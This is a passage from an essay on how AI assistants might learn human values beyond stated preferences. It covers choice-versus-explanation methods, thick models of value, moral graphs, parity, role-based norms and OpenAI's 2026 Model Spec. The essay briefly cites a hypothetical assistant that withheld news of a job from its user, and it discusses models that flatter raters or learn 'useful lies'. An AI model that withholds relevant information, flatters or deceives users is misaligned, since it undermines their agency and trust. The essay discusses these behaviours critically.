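A system can also compare what people choose with the reasons they give. Enrico Liscio, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and two colleagues tried this in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), using a large survey in which people chose between energy transition policies and could explain their choices. They assumed that people who decide by thinking about values will mention those values in their explanations. So when a choice and its explanation suggest different values, their method gives priority to the explanation. For example, if someone picks the cheapest plan but writes only about local control, the method ranks local control above cost.

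Dealing with these conflicts explicitly improved the estimates of what individuals valued. The researchers also had the system choose whom to ask for more information, based on where choices and explanations disagreed. This did not work substantially better than similar methods that ignored the disagreements.

If Maria writes about loyalty, the method would record that she cares about it, without needing to assign a value to Tom. But trusting the explanation over the choice is risky when one reason sounds better than another. Someone who gives a charity collector $10 to get rid of him will probably write about the sick children instead. How she responds to a flyer announcing his visit is better evidence than her explanation, because she can avoid him without admitting anything to anyone.

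### How people arrive at a preference

Most researchers working on aligning AI with human values use preferences and ask little about the reasons behind them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read and scored 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. Most never defined values and relied on preferences instead. The sample probably exaggerates this, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works, three of which are about training AI on human preferences or feedback. Still, the 94 papers are among the most cited in the field.

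*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against this practice. A preference only ranks one option above another, without the reason for the ranking, so it gives little guidance about new situations. If Maria refused the million out of loyalty to Tom, she would probably also refuse to sell his secrets to a newspaper. If she refused only because she had promised her mother never to drop anyone for money, she might sell them.

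Loyalty is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling someone loyal both describes and praises them. Beauty, humour and health are other examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from judgements like these, and they propose modelling a decision in three steps:

1. Evaluate. Maria judges the options separately by each concept that matters to her. She might consider what taking the million would mean for her loyalty to Tom, and what it would do for her finances.
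2. Commensurate. She tries to weigh these judgements against each other to reach an overall ranking. She may leave some options unranked.
3. Decide. She acts on whatever ranking she has.

Maria's refusal could have several explanations at the second step. She might put loyalty first however large the sum, treat loyalty as a limit on how she may earn money, or not rank Tom against the money. In the model, people can also skip steps out of habit, which would explain her refusal if she hung up before hearing the figure.

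A standard reward function does not easily capture some of this. It assigns a number to what Maria does in each situation, and her situation on Saturday may look the same whether or not she promised on Monday to help Tom move, so the designer has to think of promises in advance and include them in the description of the situation. Giving each option a single number also implies that she can always weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom. That person may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good.

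They would keep reward functions for choices such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or comfort against time, and one number can represent the result. Designers go wrong when they use that number elsewhere. The assistant that valued Tom at $100 million and then kept quiet about a job in another city made this mistake. A company would make the same mistake if it asked raters how well an answer followed instructions and then treated their ratings as a measure of what was good for them in general.

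A system could learn the three steps by working backwards from decisions, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may contain too little information. They suggest that language models could supply the meaning of words such as "loyal", within a more structured model of how people think. They present this as a research agenda and report no experiments of their own.

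They also suggest separating values from mistakes by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Errors should then be most common where careful thought takes a lot of time or attention, and choices that people made after long thought should count for more. They think this might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the reversed reward function, and it might, because the assumption is itself normative. The approach fits the case of the man who eats crisps without noticing. But it would lead a system to give less weight to Maria's refusal if she hung up at once, although people can reach a very firm decision quickly when a sacred value is at stake.

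### Who chooses the words?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes including reasons in the way systems and institutions represent what people care about. In its example, a person's wish for meaningful contact with friends becomes "engagement" to a recommender system, "daily active users" to the company, and quarterly revenue to its investors, by which point nothing is left of the original wish. Preferences make this easy because they can carry any kind of information. If someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, the recorded preference looks the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from others.

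Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative they call thick models of value. These would limit what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence, but leave open which values people hold. The models would count love, responsibility and community as values, but not passing fads, tastes or addictions. They would also record how values support each other, for instance that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues imagine a user who asks for help with their health. An assistant with such a model might work out that the user wants vitality and joy, and avoid a plan designed only to help them live as long as possible.

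One way to represent a value is as a list of what a person pays attention to when choosing. If asked about her friendship with Tom, Maria might say that she looks for times when he needs company and for things she can tell only him. An assistant with this list would have no reason to keep raising its estimate of her price, because money isn't on the list. When the distant job came up, the assistant could also use the list to point out that she could still confide in Tom by phone but couldn't sit with him when he was ill. It still wouldn't know whether she thinks friendship is better than money or incomparable with it, but for this purpose it may not need to.

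Some of the same researchers had already tried to collect values in this form. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to three deliberately divisive questions, one of them from someone seeking advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the model should pay attention to and summarised the answer on a short card. Participants then read stories about people who had moved from acting on the values on one card to acting on those on another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. Each judgement linked two cards, forming a network that the researchers called a moral graph. The values at the top were those that participants most often judged wiser than others.

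About 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't put their own value at the top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had told the system to treat them as experts. Both percentages are impressive for such divisive questions, but they measure how people felt about the process, and a participant can be satisfied with a card that describes her as wiser and kinder than she is. The study can't establish that people act on the values they endorsed, or that they would be happier with a model that acted on them.

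Another concern is that the chatbot helped people put their values into words, so some of the words may have been its own. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a value and what is merely a taste. Edelman and colleagues appeal to what most people would recognise as legitimate, but this may not help someone whose values are unusual. A shopping assistant also has to take account of tastes, since Maria's liking for apples is the whole reason to buy them.

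Edelman and colleagues' best reply is that a researcher who asks only about preferences has to make the same kind of decision. There are infinitely many pairs of options, so the researcher must pick a few to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for instance, the researcher has to ask about telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise under pressure, and only a person who already knows what integrity is would think of those questions. That seems right, but it shows only that everybody needs a vocabulary, not that any particular group of researchers has chosen a good one. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

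### When there is nothing more to learn

All these methods assume that with enough questions, a system could work out which option suits a person best. Chang disagrees, and has applied her idea of parity to the design of AI. If two careers are on a par, neither is better, so a system can't find the better one by asking more questions. She thinks it should instead recognise that the choice is hard and return it to the person, who can then commit to one of the careers.

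One way to build this is to give each option a range of values instead of a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention ranges as a way to represent gaps in people's preferences. Suppose staying near Tom scores between 60 and 70, and the distant job scores between 50 and 80. These ranges overlap, so the assistant describes both options and leaves the decision to Maria. If another firm offers a job that scores between 75 and 90, the assistant can recommend it over staying. If Maria commits to staying, the assistant should remember that the next time a similar job comes up.

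A wide range might mean only that the assistant knows too little, or it might mean that the options are on a par, and the range looks the same in both cases. If the assistant is unsure whether Maria minds long flights, it should ask her or wait for evidence. If it knows everything relevant and the options are on a par, more evidence won't help.

Handing choices back to the person can also go wrong when the offer itself is an insult. If Maria thinks Tom is emphatically better than money, as Chang would, the assistant can safely turn down every offer for him. But if she thinks the two are incomparable, a rule that returns all such choices to her would make the assistant ask her about each new offer, and being asked offends her.

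### What a good assistant would do

A human secretary would know not to bring Maria a fresh offer for Tom every morning. The secretary needs no opinion about the worth of friendship, because the job has its own standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system in the same way, with standards that suit its social role, such as tutor, recommender or general assistant. Everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate those standards. This approach is contractualist, meaning that the rules should be ones that the people who live under them could agree to.

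The evidence here is what people would accept as proper conduct for an assistant. They might agree, for example, that it should turn away people who want to buy its user's friends, tell her about good jobs even if they are far from those friends, and leave the decision to her. An assistant that followed these rules would treat Maria well under almost any explanation of her refusal. Tom would also have a say in the rules, since he has a stake in how other people's assistants treat him.

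Companies already do something a little like this when they ask raters to apply written guidelines. OpenAI's expert testers were better than ordinary users at spotting the trouble with GPT-4o. This supports judging a system by its role, although OpenAI wrote the testers' standard itself, without negotiating it with anyone. A role also leaves out much of what a system needs to know. Even if the shopping assistant follows the norms of its role, it still has to find out whether Maria likes apples.

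The more serious objection is that the accepted norms of a role can be unjust. In some places people regard bribery and favouritism as ordinary ways to get things done. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, warn that a model aligned with local expectations there would come under pressure to help users arrange bribes. They agree that preferences are the wrong target but don't think negotiation solves the problem. If the parties to an agreement have bad values, they may simply approve those values in the agreement.

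They propose a fixed minimum that no agreement could override. An AI system should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond this minimum, people and cultures could differ widely. In their view, what matters is the AI that people would want on reflection, which often differs from the AI that people reward. For example, people say they want honest answers but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

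This is a useful reply to flattery, but the floor doesn't help with Maria's refusal of the million. She can legally keep Tom or sell him, and neither decision depends on a factual error. Kazeev and Phan would presumably treat her choice as a trade-off that people may settle for themselves. The floor can also fail to exclude an unjust norm. A rule that wives should stay at home needn't involve dishonesty, and the law in some countries has supported it.

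The experiment in Riyadh suggests that negotiation could sometimes do better than its critics fear. Most of the men there privately rejected the rule against wives working outside the home, so they might have dropped it in a secret ballot, though the women would need votes too. Agreement is a good way to remove rules like this, which survive because people misjudge each other. But the critics are partly right, because where a majority sincerely supports an unjust rule, a ballot would only confirm it.

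### In defence of informed preferences

Each of these proposals makes what Maria gets depend partly on other people's judgement. Researchers choose the vocabulary of values, negotiators choose the norms of the role, and somebody has to set the floor. A defender of preferences can argue that it would be less paternalistic to give people what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. These informed preferences deal with many of the standard examples. Sam wouldn't choose the wasabi if he knew what it was, and Alice, on reflection, would want to start her paper sooner. Maria would presumably still refuse the offer if she were told it was real and had a week to consider it.

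This position is stronger than its critics sometimes admit, because it also covers preferences about options people don't have. Many students' wish for everyone to leave TikTok was such a preference, and Maria could have an informed preference for a world in which nobody sells friends.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. Their main objection is that people change in ways that have nothing to do with information. Someone may take up a new way of life, or practise an art until they come to love it. People also adapt to bad circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities for years may stop wanting more. It is hard to say whether a system should serve people's earlier preferences or their later ones. If it serves whatever they want at the moment, it may have a reason to make them want things that are easy to provide.

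Edelman and colleagues add that somebody has to decide what counts as being fully informed. In Maria's case, they would have to decide whether she needs to know what the million would buy, or what it is like to have no friends. Economists who ignore choices made under addiction must similarly decide which conditions to exclude. Nobody can settle these questions from preferences alone, so these methods also rely on an outsider's view of what is good for people. But the outsider has a smaller role here, because deciding which facts Maria should hear before she chooses interferes with her less than deciding which of her concerns are real values.

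That advantage disappears if the system predicts what Maria would choose with the facts instead of giving them to her, because the prediction is still somebody else's opinion about her. Kazeev and Phan point out that overconfidence can help people stick to a treatment or train for a marathon, so a system that aims only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. With that limit in place, the natural way to find out what Maria would want if she knew more is to tell her more and see what she decides.

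### OpenAI's position in late 2026

OpenAI has moved towards a similar view. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) presented the Spec mainly as a system for deciding whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's goal was to benefit humanity, but it did not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. OpenAI argued that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. For example, when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first asking the user to justify it ethically.

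On 29 October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's definition of it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Within OpenAI's safety limits, models should serve what people value, and should normally treat an instruction as the clearest sign of what that is.

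Instructions are therefore evidence about values, and other evidence can supplement them. A new section covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand someone's intentions and preferences. By default, models should also follow relevant social and professional norms. There are limits to what a model may infer, though. Users can ask it to argue from a particular point of view, but according to Newsroom America it shouldn't adopt one just because it expects them to like it.

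*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI on what a model should do when a user might want something different on reflection. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations nobody foresaw, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The company's example is a user about to send an angry email. The model can mention that they may regret it and help them think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

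Suppose Maria tells her assistant to block anyone who offers money for Tom. Under this guidance, the assistant should do so without working out whether she believes in incomparability. If an offer of the distant job then arrives, the assistant should tell her about it, recognising that her instruction was about people trying to buy a friend. It might mention that she would see much less of Tom. The choice would remain hers even if the assistant was confident that she would regret it.

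This works well for Maria, mostly because she can give instructions and correct mistakes. It works less well for someone whose instructions come from social pressure. A student who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok may still ask for help with posting every day, and an assistant that follows her instruction will leave her under the same pressure.

Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is much like the old one in substance. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so neither a reader nor a model can learn from them what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Edelman and colleagues had made a related complaint about an earlier version, which they grouped with other attempts to write values down as ordinary text. They argue that such documents have no agreed structure behind the words, and so need constant patching as vague principles fail in new situations. For example,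 an AI moderator following a written rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new ways to teach them the five values. It has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Their replies will be stated reasons, and OpenAI will decide which to act on.
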